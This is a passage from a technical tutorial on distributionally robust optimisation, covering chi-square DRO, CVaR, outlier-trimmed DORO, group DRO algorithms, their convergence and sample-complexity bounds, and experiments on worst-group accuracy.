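*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves this ordering for the larger, squared radius, and *Contextures* (2025) repeats that result, but the ordering already holds for the smaller radius. For a given minimum share, CVaR is therefore at least as tight a bound as chi-square DRO. Hashimoto and colleagues chose the chi-square ball because it is straightforward to optimise and outperformed balls based on similar divergences in their experiments.

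### A tight bound and a loose one

How close the bound comes to the worst group's loss depends on how much losses vary within groups. Suppose 80% of users each have a loss of 0.2 and the other 20% each have a loss of 1.0. The worst distribution in a ball of radius 4 consists entirely of the minority, so the bound is 1.0, exactly the minority's loss. The dual formula agrees. For any threshold between 0.2 and 1.0, only the minority exceeds it, and the expression becomes

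$$\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{0.2\,(1-\eta)^2}+\eta = (1-\eta)+\eta = 1$$

Now let the loss be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and suppose the model is wrong on 10% of the majority's examples and 30% of the minority's. The overall error rate is 0.14. The worst distribution no longer follows the boundary between the groups, because it can collect the errors from both. Raising the share of errors from p to q costs a divergence of (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)), so the highest error rate in the ball is

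$$p+\sqrt{r\,p\,(1-p)} = 0.14+\sqrt{4\times 0.14\times 0.86}\approx 0.83$$

No real group has an error rate above 0.30, but CVaR gives 0.70 because the worst fifth of the losses contains all the errors, which are 14% of the data, and correct answers that make up another 6%. With the radius of 16, the bound reaches its maximum of 1.

The formula for the chi-square bound contains only the overall error rate, so it cannot distinguish a model that spreads its errors evenly from one that concentrates them on a minority. It can even give a better score to the model that does worse on the minority. A model with an error rate of 15% in both groups scores about 0.86, which is worse than the 0.83 of the model with a 30% error rate on the minority. At radius 4, every model with an overall error rate of 20% or more gets the maximum score.

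Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that for chi-square and similar divergences, the worst-case error rate under zero-one loss rises and falls with the ordinary error rate until the worst case reaches 1. A developer who chose settings by the worst-case error rate would therefore choose the model with the fewest errors on average, which is what DRO was meant to avoid.

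The argument is weaker for the smoother losses used in training, but it is still a concern. Hu and colleagues show that a perfectly flexible model trained on the full data distribution would make the same predictions under DRO as under average-loss training. They also show that, for models with a single numerical output, any solution DRO reaches is also a solution of average-loss training with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. Steeper losses are more sensitive to mislabelled or very unusual examples.

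In Hu and colleagues' experiments with linear models, DRO had a higher ordinary error rate than average-loss training on all eight datasets. Under an adversarial change in the mix of classes, DRO's error rate was higher on five datasets and lower on only two. These figures are for a ball based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of distance between distributions, and the chi-square results were similar. When they allowed only the proportions of predefined groups to change, the error rate under such shifts fell on seven of the eight datasets, but this method requires group labels.

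The equivalence holds for perfectly flexible models but not for a model that has to compromise, such as the single number in the toy problem. DRO's effect on a flexible classifier is harder to predict. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the minority implied by DRO may differ from the groups that have suffered historical bias, and they consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions.

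The case for protecting the worst-off group comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle favours the arrangement that is best for whoever is worst off. Rawls argued that such an arrangement is also stable, because minorities have reason to consent to it. Hashimoto and colleagues apply this argument to users who can leave, treating accuracy as the resource to distribute. They also cite three criticisms from the 1970s, but leave the philosophical dispute open. Altham objected that the worst-off group is an abstraction rather than an actual demographic group or individual. This objection fits the chi-square worst case well, since that may be a collection of errors from every group. Mueller and colleagues objected to the principle's extreme aversion to risk. Harsanyi preferred to maximise total welfare with diminishing returns, so that a gain counts for more when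 it goes to someone badly off. In practice chi-square DRO comes close to Harsanyi's alternative, because at a fixed threshold it minimises an average in which large losses count disproportionately.

### Keeping a group above a minimum share

Average-loss retraining can make an even split between groups unstable. Proposition 4, also from Hashimoto and colleagues, gives conditions under which every group keeps at least a minimum share $\alpha_{\min}$ of the users. Each group must start above that share and also make up more than that share of new arrivals. Every group's retention must be below some maximum $\nu_{\max}$, and the total number of users must not exceed what the arrivals could sustain at that maximum. Group k then stays above the minimum share in the next round if its loss satisfies

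$$R_k \;\le\; \nu^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1-\nu_{\max}}{\alpha_{\min}}\cdot\frac{b_k}{\sum_j b_j}\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the retention rate the group needs, and $\nu^{-1}$ converts it into the loss at which that fraction of users stays. Suppose the minimum share is 20% and the maximum retention rate is 90%. A group that supplies half of the new users needs a retention rate of 1 − (0.1/0.2) × 0.5, or 75%. A group that supplies a quarter needs 87.5%, because fewer new users replace the ones it loses.

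If the chi-square worst case is below this limit for every group in every round, each group's actual loss is also below it, and no group ever falls below the minimum share. The developer does not need to know who belongs to which group. However, Hashimoto and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to verify in practice. Checking it would require knowing the retention function and the number of new users in each unlabelled group.

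The bound is also loose. If the fraction of users who leave equals the error rate, a retention rate of 75% allows an error rate of 25%. But at radius 4, the worst-case error rate is below 25% only if the overall error rate is below about 1.4%. Few services could achieve that, and a group might be safe at a much higher overall error rate. Proposition 4 gives a reason to expect DRO to help, but not a practical test of whether a particular group is safe.

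### The simulation and the autocomplete study

Hashimoto and colleagues repeated their simulation of two equal groups with DRO instead of average-loss training. Accuracy on the minority stayed near 0.8 instead of collapsing as before. They used the logistic loss with a threshold of 0.95, the best value for a minimum share of 20%, and found similar results for other minimum shares below 50%. When the classifier gives both classes equal probability, the logistic loss is about 0.69, so at this threshold neither correctly classified examples nor narrowly misclassified ones affected training.

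They also varied how unequal the groups were in size. When the minority made up only 1% of the data, accuracy on it was still about 75%. In the three-group simulation of median estimation, equal shares were the only stable outcome under DRO. These tests are favourable to DRO, since in the two-group simulation a single boundary classifies both groups well and DRO only has to keep the model near it.

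Hashimoto and colleagues tested text autocompletion with real people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They used a corpus of 366,361 tweets, divided by estimated dialect into African-American English and what they call Standard-American English. They made five mixtures, in which African-American English made up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the tweets. They trained two simple models on each mixture, one with average loss and one with DRO, for a total of ten autocomplete systems. Each model predicts a word from the one before it.

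The study consisted of 1,000 tasks, 50 for each combination of system and dialect. In each task, a participant retyped ten tweets in one dialect, using an on-screen keyboard with suggestions from one of the systems, and then filled in a survey. For the minority dialect, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale and retention from 0.7 to 0.85. Satisfaction and retention for the majority dialect fell slightly.

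Retention here means the fraction of participants who said they would use the suggestions in their own writing. Nobody had the chance to leave a service or return to it. Hashimoto and colleagues calculated user numbers over time by interpolating the survey results between the five mixtures and putting them into their update rule. The growing difference in user numbers between DRO and average-loss training is therefore inferred from one round of surveys.

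The survey measures are also indirect. Participants typed tweets assigned without regard to how they spoke or wrote, so someone given "minority" tweets might have been typing an unfamiliar dialect. The satisfaction score came from a question about how happy they were with the task, although the survey had another question specifically about the suggestions. The study is good evidence that DRO changes a language model in ways people notice when typing the less common dialect, but much weaker evidence about whether speakers of that dialect would keep using it.

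### Noisy examples look like a minority

Chi-square DRO identifies badly served users by their high losses, but mislabelled examples have high losses too. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong, and the model has the same high loss on all of those examples and the same low loss on everything else. In the worst case at radius 4, the mislabelled examples receive 0.02 + √(4 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 30% of the total weight. At radius 16, they receive 58%. CVaR at 20% is less sensitive to label errors because it caps each example's weight at five times the average, which limits the mislabelled examples to 10% of the total.

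Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether a method could protect unknown groups and also resist outliers. Zhai and colleagues found that outliers were a problem on real data, using COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with 5,049 training examples. Both CVaR and chi-square DRO were less accurate than average-loss training, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. Zhai and colleagues then removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining data, both DRO methods were stable and performed well. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, average-loss training got slightly worse, while both DRO methods got much worse.

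The label-flipping test is the more convincing of the two because the flipped labels were certainly wrong. Removing the hardest fifth of the data might also have removed correctly labelled people for whom the model performed badly.

Zhai and colleagues' remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO), discards the small fraction ε of each batch with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. The developer chooses ε, ideally no smaller than the true fraction of outliers. They tested DORO on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The table shows worst-group accuracies in per cent. They used 16 overlapping groups for CelebA, so the CelebA figures are not comparable with results for the usual four.

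| Dataset | Average loss | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-square DRO | Chi-square with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

DORO improved worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons, but by varying amounts. For chi-square DRO on CelebA, the gain was about half a point, well within the margin of error of two to three points, and average accuracy fell from 83.9% to 82.2%. Most of the improvement in worst-group accuracy over average-loss training on that dataset came from DRO itself, which also cut average accuracy from 95% to about 83%. DORO made training steadier, though worst-group accuracy still varied more between passes through the data than under average-loss training.

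Trimming cannot tell a mislabelled example from a member of a very small group. The smallest CelebA group in these tests made up about 0.8% of the data, and in some of the runs ε was 1%, enough to discard the whole group if its members had the highest losses. The theoretical guarantee reflects this. It limits the worst group's loss to three times the DORO objective or to

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}}$$

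whichever is larger, where σ² is an upper limit on the average squared loss. With a share of 0.008 and ε at 0.005, the second term is about 27σ, too large to be useful.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, raise a different criticism of DORO. Zhai and colleagues prove their results for the model that minimises the DORO objective, but they don't guarantee that their algorithm finds that model or comes close. Li and colleagues offer an efficient algorithm with a proven error bound that grows with √ε, but it applies to linear models and uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far data points have to move to turn one distribution into another. DRO then amounts to average-loss training with a penalty on the model's weights, which doesn't make a badly served group count for more. The guarantee therefore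 covers movements of data points rather than changes in how much each group counts.

Other papers build on DORO more directly. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds the same kind of filter to another DRO method. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) extends the idea to survival models, which predict the time until an event such as death. In these models, one patient's loss depends on the other patients, so discarding the highest losses is not straightforward. When each loss depends on only one example, the CVaR version of DORO is a special case of their method.

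In their simulation, 90% of the training data came from a majority, 8% from a minority and 2% from outliers. They scored each model by how often it put pairs of patients in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. Chi-square DRO fluctuated widely during training. The standard model was stable but scored only about 0.55 on its worst group, while the new method, with a trimming level of 5%, reached about 0.70. That level was above the outliers' share of the data and below the minority's, but a developer without labels could not have known this.

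On data from breast cancer patients with artificially added outliers, the linear version of the new method scored 0.613 on the worst group, compared with 0.574 for chi-square DRO and 0.501 for a standard model. On a second medical dataset, the scores were 0.631, 0.626 and 0.618, and these differences were much smaller than the variation between runs. Trimming therefore helps when outliers are a large part of the problem, but the benefit depends on the data.

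### Choosing the settings without labels

In theory, the developer should set α to the smallest group's share of the data. In the CelebA experiments by Zhai and colleagues, both DORO methods reached their highest worst-group accuracy at α = 0.25, about 30 times that share. Setting α to the actual share, 0.008, would have concentrated training on the hardest 0.8% of the examples, where noise is most common. Developers therefore have to find the best value by experiment, and to do that they need some way to recognise a good model.

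Duchi and Namkoong suggest two ways to tune a model without group labels for every example. One is to sort the data by outcome, divide it into five equal parts, hold back a fifth of each part, and choose the setting with the lowest loss on the worst held-back set. The other is to tune the model on a small dataset collected from people it is known to serve worse than average. Both worked well in their simulations, with a moderate drop in average performance, but neither guarantees protection for a group that differs from the ones used for tuning.

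Zhai and colleagues chose their models by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels, so the results in the table show what DRO can achieve when someone has labelled part of the data. They also tried several ways of choosing models without labels, such as picking the lowest CVaR on the validation set, and found none satisfactory. Kim and colleagues, however, chose models by the worst fraction of validation losses and still improved the worst group's score on the breast cancer data. Two-stage methods, which guess the groups from a first model's errors, face the same problem of choosing settings. A developer who can label even a modest validation set has a much better chance of finding a model that helps the worst group.

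## Training against the worst labelled group

A developer who has group labels for the training data can use group DRO, which trains against whichever group currently has the highest loss. The model does not need the labels to make predictions. But someone first has to decide which groups to label, and a poor choice can cancel the benefit.

### Choosing the groups

The attribute behind a shortcut may not be recorded in the data, or it may be one of many that could matter. Sagawa and colleagues simulated this on CelebA by withholding the labels for gender, the spurious attribute, and supplying labels for five others. Wearing lipstick is related to gender, while eyeglasses, smiling, double chin and oval face were distractors. Combined with hair colour, these five attributes made 64 groups.

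Group DRO with the imprecise groups reached 78.9% worst-group accuracy on the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the exact groups and 37.8% for average-loss training. All three used a strong weight penalty. The imprecise groups therefore gave about 84% of the exact groups' gain over average-loss training.

Training against the worst group does much worse when the labelled groups miss the cause of the problem. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* gives the example of a diagnostic model for chest X-rays that was more accurate for one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex did not help. Researchers later found that men and women differed in how often their X-rays showed chest drains and ECG wires, which the model used as signs of disease. Once they balanced the test data for these objects, the model was equally accurate for both sexes.

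The study recreates this situation in four datasets: handwritten digits, chest X-rays, CelebA and online comments. In the training data, a shortcut attribute matches the label for 95% of one population and 80% of the other. In the test data, it matches only half the time, so it doesn't help predict the label. The table shows results for some of the 15 groupings, averaged over group DRO and a method that samples all groups equally often.

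| Groups used in training | Accuracy on the worse-served population (%) | Gap between the populations (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (average-loss training) | 70.5 | 6.4 |
| Population | 69.4 | 7.2 |
| Random groups | 69.3 | 7.5 |
| Shortcut and label | 77.9 | 3.2 |
| Shortcut and label, each group split at random | 77.8 | 4.1 |
| Shortcut and label, half of the group labels wrong | 74.1 | 5.6 |
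| Shortcut, label and population | 79.2 | 2.0 |

Grouping by population to address a gap between populations worked no better than grouping at random. Both scored slightly lower than training on average loss, but the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Across all four datasets and four mitigation methods, grouping by population lowered overall test performance in 10 of 16 experiments.

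Group weights can change how much each group counts, but not which examples it contains. Since the shortcut works for at least 80% of each population, it works for at least 80% of any mixture of the two. Grouping by shortcut and label puts the examples where the shortcut fails in separate groups, and the algorithm can raise the weight of those groups until the shortcut is no better than chance.

The table also helps explain the CelebA result. Lipstick acts as a noisy label for gender, and the distractors split the groups further, but neither does much harm. A developer who is unsure which of several attributes matters can therefore include them all, as long as the groups do not become too small.

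These experiments cover only spurious correlations. In the toy problem with groups at −1 and 1, the two populations need different models, so population is the right grouping. A gap in accuracy shows that something is wrong, but the developer has to find the cause before choosing the groups.

### A game between a model and its group weights

Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the expected loss of group g, and let the weights $q_1, \dots, q_m$ describe a mixture of the m groups. They cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Group DRO solves

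$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_{g=1}^m q_g L_g(\theta)$$

For a fixed model, the weighted sum of group losses is again largest when all the weight is on the worst group, or is spread over groups that tie for the highest loss. For example, four groups might have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.5. The sum is 0.55 with equal weights and reaches its maximum of 1.5 when all the weight is on the fourth group.

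An algorithm could train on only the worst group at every step, but it might never converge. In the toy problem, the best model is at θ = 0. Just to the left of 0, the group at 1 has the higher loss, and its gradient, of size 2, moves the model right. Just to the right of 0, the other group has the higher loss, and its equally large gradient moves the model left. Neither gradient shrinks to zero near the solution, so the model keeps overshooting. With equal weights on the groups, the two gradients cancel at 0. Sagawa and colleagues observed instability in some settings with an earlier algorithm that picked the worst group at each iteration.

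The formula describes a game in which one player chooses θ to lower the weighted loss and the other chooses the group weights to raise it. If the losses are convex in θ, then under mild conditions neither player gains by moving second. In the toy problem, if the weights are chosen first and one group has weight q, the lowest possible weighted loss is 4q(1 − q), which is largest at q = 1/2, where it equals 1. If θ is chosen first, the best choice is θ = 0, and the worst-group loss is again 1.

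The maximum makes group DRO sensitive to a single outlier group. If the fourth group's loss of 1.5 comes from wrong labels that no model can predict, improving the other three groups does not lower the objective. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, offer the average of the k highest group losses as an alternative. With k = 2 in the example, the objective is (0.4 + 1.5)/2 = 0.95, so improving the third group also lowers it. This is CVaR applied to groups instead of examples, since it caps each group's weight at 1/k. The average protects the worst group less when that group's high loss is a real failure of the model.

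### One round of the algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues update the model and the group weights in turn. Here "weights" means the group weights $q_g$, and "parameters" means the model's θ. The developer chooses one step size for each, $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$. The weights usually start equal, and each round has four steps:

1. Pick a group g at random, with the same probability for every group, and draw an example (x, y) from it.
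2. Multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell(\theta;(x,y)))$, so that a higher loss raises it more.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Take a gradient step scaled by the group's new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla\ell(\theta;(x,y))$.

The weight update is easiest to follow in its full-information form, which uses the losses of all groups at once. Take the four losses from before, equal starting weights of 0.25 and a step size of 1:

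| Group | Loss | Factor, exp(loss) | Weight after one update | Weight after a second, with the same losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.49 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

The third group's weight falls even though its loss is the second highest, because the fourth group's weight grows much faster. After many rounds, each group's weight is proportional to the exponential of the step size times its total past loss, so a group that has done badly for a long time keeps a high weight for a while after it improves. The example uses a large step size of 1 only to make the change visible. With a step size of 0.01, the first update would raise the fourth group's weight only from 0.25 to 0.252.

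The actual algorithm samples one group at a time. If it picks the fourth group first, that group's weight rises to 0.60 and the others fall to 0.13 each. If it picks the first group, that group's weight rises too, even though its loss is the lowest. Over many steps, groups with larger losses gain more weight, but only because every group is equally likely to be picked. If the algorithm picked groups by their share of the data, a common group with a small loss could gain weight faster than a rare group with a large loss.

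In practice, Sagawa and colleagues process examples in small batches and add momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next. Their method takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data, because computing losses and gradients takes up most of the time.

A developer can give a group more influence by multiplying its loss or by sampling it more often. The two methods have the same effect on average, but the noise in the gradient differs. A random batch of 128 Waterbirds images contains, on average, 1.5 of the training set's 56 images of waterbirds on land. To give that group a weight of 0.25, the developer could multiply the loss on those one or two images by about 21, or fill 32 of the 128 places with images from the group. Sampling more often bases the group's gradient on many more images per batch.

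The difference matters more in private training, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the model. The standard method caps each example's gradient, which can undo the extra weight on a minority. In *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026) therefore draw examples from each group in proportion to its weight and adjust the cap to match. Their method achieved higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods without lowering average accuracy.

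### Why the two players approach the best model

The proof that this works uses regret, which is the difference between a player's total result over all rounds and what the best single choice would have achieved against the same moves by the opponent. That choice is one fixed set of parameters for the model and one fixed group for the adversary. A method is called no-regret if its regret per round tends to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the opponent does. Gradient descent has this property for convex losses, and so does exponential weighting.

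Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025) set out the argument for group DRO in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries*. Let V be the lowest possible worst-group loss and A the average weighted loss over the T rounds played.

- The best model has a loss of at most V on every group, so its weighted loss would have been at most V in every round. If the model's regret per round is r, then A is at most V + r.
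- If the adversary's regret per round is s, no group's average loss over the rounds exceeds A + s. Otherwise the adversary would have done better by choosing that group throughout.
- Together, these limits mean that every group's average loss is at most V + r + s.

That limit applies to the average loss of T different models, but the developer needs only one. Averaging the parameters from all rounds gives a single model $\bar\theta$. If the losses are convex, each group's loss at the average parameters is no higher than the average of its losses in the individual rounds. The result is

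$$\max_g L_g(\bar\theta) - \min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) \;\le\; \frac{\text{Regret}_\theta + \text{Regret}_q}{T}$$

If both regrets grow like √T, the excess worst-group loss falls like 1/√T. Four times as many rounds halve it.

This guarantee depends on the averaging. In median estimation with groups at −1 and 1, the group losses are 1 + θ and 1 − θ for θ between them. Suppose θ starts at 0.5, the weights start equal, both step sizes are 0.1 and the updates use full information. The group at −1 has the higher loss and gains weight, which moves θ towards −1. By the time θ reaches 0, that group has about 73% of the weight, so θ continues to about −0.5. The other group then gains weight and moves θ back towards 1.

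This cycle takes about 65 rounds and does not die out, so the model from the last round can have a worst-group loss of up to 1.5, although the lowest possible worst-group loss is 1. The average of θ over the first 1,000 rounds is within 0.01 of its optimal value, 0.

Some newer methods provide guarantees for the last round instead, which removes the need for averaging. *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026) develops such methods and tests them on a classifier trained to minimise its worst-group loss. The methods still require the problem to be convex for one player and concave for the other.

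### How many samples are enough

For their own algorithm, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the expected excess worst-group loss of the averaged model after T rounds is at most

$$m\sqrt{\frac{40\,(R^2 G^2 + M^2 \log m)}{T}}$$

Here R limits the size of the parameter vector, G limits how steeply the loss can change, and M limits the loss itself. The proof assumes that the loss is convex and that each round uses a fresh example from the chosen group's distribution.

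The bound falls as 1/√T but grows in proportion to the number of groups, m. If all three limits are 1, guaranteeing an excess loss of at most 0.1 takes about 150,000 rounds with 4 groups and about 85 million with 64. These figures are upper limits, and training may need far fewer rounds, but splitting the data into many groups could still require much more computation.

Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, reduced the factor m to √m by changing how the algorithm picks groups. Their algorithm picks group g with probability $q_g$, rather than uniformly, and takes a full gradient step on an example from that group. Groups with high weights therefore supply most of the training examples.

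The algorithm now rarely samples groups with low weights. To correct for this, it divides the observed loss by the probability of picking the group, so a group with a weight of 0.05 gets 20 times the usual update when it is picked. On average, each group's update is then the same as with full information. The method comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines and sees only the payout of the machine they play.

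For the adversary's step size, Soma and colleagues balance two terms in the bound on excess loss:

$$\frac{mM^2\eta_q}{2} + \frac{\log m}{\eta_q T}$$

where M is again the limit on the loss. With a large step size, the weights react too strongly to single noisy losses, which increases the first term. With a small step size, they take too long to find the worst group, which increases the second. The best choice is proportional to 1/√T, and both terms then fall at that rate. With the same limits as before, Soma and colleagues' bound requires about 3,000 rounds for 4 groups and 107,000 for 64.

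They also tested linear models on census data from 48,842 people, divided into six groups by race and sex. Both of their algorithms converged faster than the original. On synthetic data with 10, 50 and 100 groups, their advantage grew with the number of groups, as the theory predicts.

Zhang and colleagues found that the proof by Soma and colleagues did not properly handle the dependence between the two players, whose moves depend on each other's earlier moves and on the same random samples. They proved a bound of nearly the same size with a different bandit method. They also analysed a version that draws one example from each of the m groups in every round. Its error after T rounds has no factor of m or √m, but each round uses m examples, so the total number of examples is no lower.

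Bai and colleagues allow the number of examples to vary from round to round, for instance when labels come from human reviewers whose availability changes. If a round allows r examples, one comes from a group picked according to the weights and the others from different groups picked at random. Using four examples per round instead of one halves the error after a given number of rounds, while the total number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy stays the same. The developer can also stop at any time and doesn't have to fix the number of rounds in advance.

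The table compares the methods for convex losses, where ε is the excess loss. It omits constants and treats the bounds on the loss, gradient and parameters as fixed.

| Method | Examples per round | Excess loss after T rounds | Total examples for an excess loss of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 1 | m √(log m / T) | m² log m / ε² |
| Soma and colleagues, exponential weights | 1 | √(m log m / T) | m log m / ε² |
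| Soma and colleagues, second algorithm | 1 | √(m / T) | m / ε² |
| Zhang and colleagues, all groups | m | √(log m / T) | m log m / ε² |
| Zhang and colleagues, one group | 1 | √(m log m / T) | m log m / ε² |
| Bai and colleagues | r | √(m log m / (rT)) | m log m / ε² |

No method can do much better in general. Soma and colleagues proved that any algorithm needs at least on the order of m/ε² examples on some convex problems. In their construction, all groups but one have their lowest loss at one end of an interval, the last has its lowest loss at the other end, and random noise hides the group losses. If all groups are equally hard, the best model is in the middle. If one of the groups other than the last is slightly harder than the rest, the best model is at the end where that group's loss is lowest.

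An algorithm needs about 1/ε² examples from a group to detect a difference of size ε. It doesn't know which group might be harder, so it has to check all m groups, which takes about m/ε² examples in total. Zhang and colleagues accept this lower bound, and their result is within a factor of log m of it. The factor of m therefore comes from the number of groups, and a better proof couldn't remove it.

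### Groups with little data

These results assume that the developer can draw as many examples as needed from any group, but a rare group may have only a few dozen. Zhang and colleagues also study fixed budgets, where group i has $n_i$ examples and the smallest group has $n_{\min}$. Their better method takes larger batches from larger groups. Apart from constants and logarithms, its excess loss on group i is

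$$\frac{1}{n_{\min}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

With the Waterbirds group sizes, this is about 0.15 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.035 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Learning from each group alone would give about 0.13 and 0.017. So the smallest group loses little from sharing a model with the others, but its own size still limits what the method can guarantee, however the groups are weighted.

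### When only a few groups can be the worst

The lower bound comes from problems in which the groups are almost equally hard. Real groups often differ more in difficulty. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán, 2024) calls a problem (λ, β)-sparse if, for every possible model, there is a set of at most β groups whose losses are all at least λ higher than those of the remaining groups. The set can differ from model to model.

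Their algorithm first draws a fixed sample from every group. In each round, it uses these samples to estimate the group losses, looks for a large enough gap and lets the adversary choose only among the groups above it. If there is no such gap, all groups stay in play. For K groups and a model with n parameters, the number of examples is on the order of

$$\frac{Kn}{\lambda^2} + \frac{\beta}{\epsilon^2}$$

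apart from logarithms and a term that does not depend on the number of groups. With 100 groups, 10 parameters, λ = 0.2, β = 5 and ε = 0.01, this is 25,000 + 50,000 = 75,000. The corresponding figure without sparsity is 100/0.01², or a million.

The first term makes this version impractical for large models. With a million parameters instead of 10, that term alone would be 2.5 billion. Nguyen and colleagues also give a version that avoids the dependence on n when the target error is much smaller than λ. Another finds the best λ automatically but requires heavy computation. In their experiments, the sparsity condition held near the best model on real data, and the algorithms needed significantly fewer examples than the methods they were compared with.

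The condition is strict because it has to hold for every model, including the best one. Group DRO tends to make the highest group losses equal at that model, and all the groups that tie count towards β. The benefit is therefore largest when there are many groups and most are easy, as may happen when a developer forms groups by combining several attributes without knowing which of them matters.

### Neural networks

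None of the convergence rates above applies to a neural network, because its loss is not convex in its parameters. Without convexity, gradient descent is no longer guaranteed to have low regret, since a fixed set of parameters far from the current ones might do much better. Averaging the parameters is also no longer justified, because the average of two good networks can be a bad one. In their experiments, Sagawa and colleagues evaluated networks from particular points in training, not averages over all rounds. They report that the algorithm was stable on these networks, though their theorem does not guarantee this.

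Theorists have proved weaker results for non-convex problems. *Stochastic Momentum Methods for Non-smooth Non-Convex Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Optimization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a class of problems that includes group DRO. Its methods use momentum or updates like those of Adam, a popular optimiser for neural networks. The number of iterations they need grows as 1/ε⁵, compared with 1/ε⁶ for earlier methods, so halving ε multiplies it by 32 instead of 64.

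In this result, ε measures how close the method comes to a stationary point, where the slope of the objective is zero. It does not measure excess worst-group loss. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (Khan and Xu, 2026) also allows more complicated objectives for the adversary, but it too guarantees only a point that is nearly stationary for both players.

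A stationary point can be a very bad model. For example, a common type of artificial neuron outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. If that happens for every training example, small changes to the parameters don't change the output, so the gradient is zero and training stops, even though a different set of parameters might fit every group well.

In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result, but only for a single neuron. Under the group weights that are worst for the best possible neuron, their trained neuron's squared loss is at most a constant C times the best neuron's worst-group loss, plus ε. They assume the inputs in every group are well spread out and rarely extreme, but allow the labels to be arbitrarily wrong.

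The constant C is greater than 1, but the theorem doesn't give its value. If C were 10 and the best neuron had a worst-group loss of 0.02, the guarantee would allow a loss of 0.2. No efficient algorithm can guarantee C = 1 in this setting, even with a single group. No comparable result exists for a network with millions of neurons, so a developer has to measure what the algorithm achieves.

Even perfect optimisation would leave a gap between training and test performance, because neural network training reuses a fixed training set many times and so minimises the worst group's loss on that set. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss on any group, so adjusting the group weights has little effect, whatever the network's accuracy on new examples.

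## Regularising so that small groups are not memorised

A network that fits every training example is nearly optimal for both average loss and group DRO. If one group's loss were 0.002 and another's 0.001, group DRO with a step size of 0.01 would need about 100,000 weight updates to change the ratio of their weights by a factor of 2.7. At that point, we can't tell from the training losses whether the network has learned to recognise a group or only memorised its examples.

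Sagawa and colleagues found that large networks fit the small groups in training but do not generalise to new examples from them. Group DRO worked far better once regularisation stopped the networks from fitting all the training data.

### Three training regimes

Sagawa and colleagues used a pretrained image classifier, ResNet50, for Waterbirds and CelebA, and a pretrained language model, BERT, for MultiNLI. They trained each network on average loss and, separately, with group DRO, and varied the regularisation.

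In standard training, ResNet50 had its usual weight penalty of 0.0001 and made 300 passes through Waterbirds or 50 through CelebA. BERT had no penalty and made 20 passes through MultiNLI. The second regime raised ResNet50's penalty to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. It also used a lower learning rate to keep training stable, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the penalty. The third regime kept the standard settings but stopped training ResNet50 after one pass and BERT after three.

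The table shows accuracies in per cent. "ERM" stands for average-loss training.

| Regime | Dataset | ERM, worst group in training | ERM, worst group in test | DRO, worst group in training | DRO, worst group in test | Average test accuracy, ERM / DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 | 97.3 / 97.4 |
| | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 | 94.8 / 94.7 |
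| | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 | 82.5 / 82.0 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 | 95.7 / 96.6 |
| | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 | 95.8 / 93.5 |
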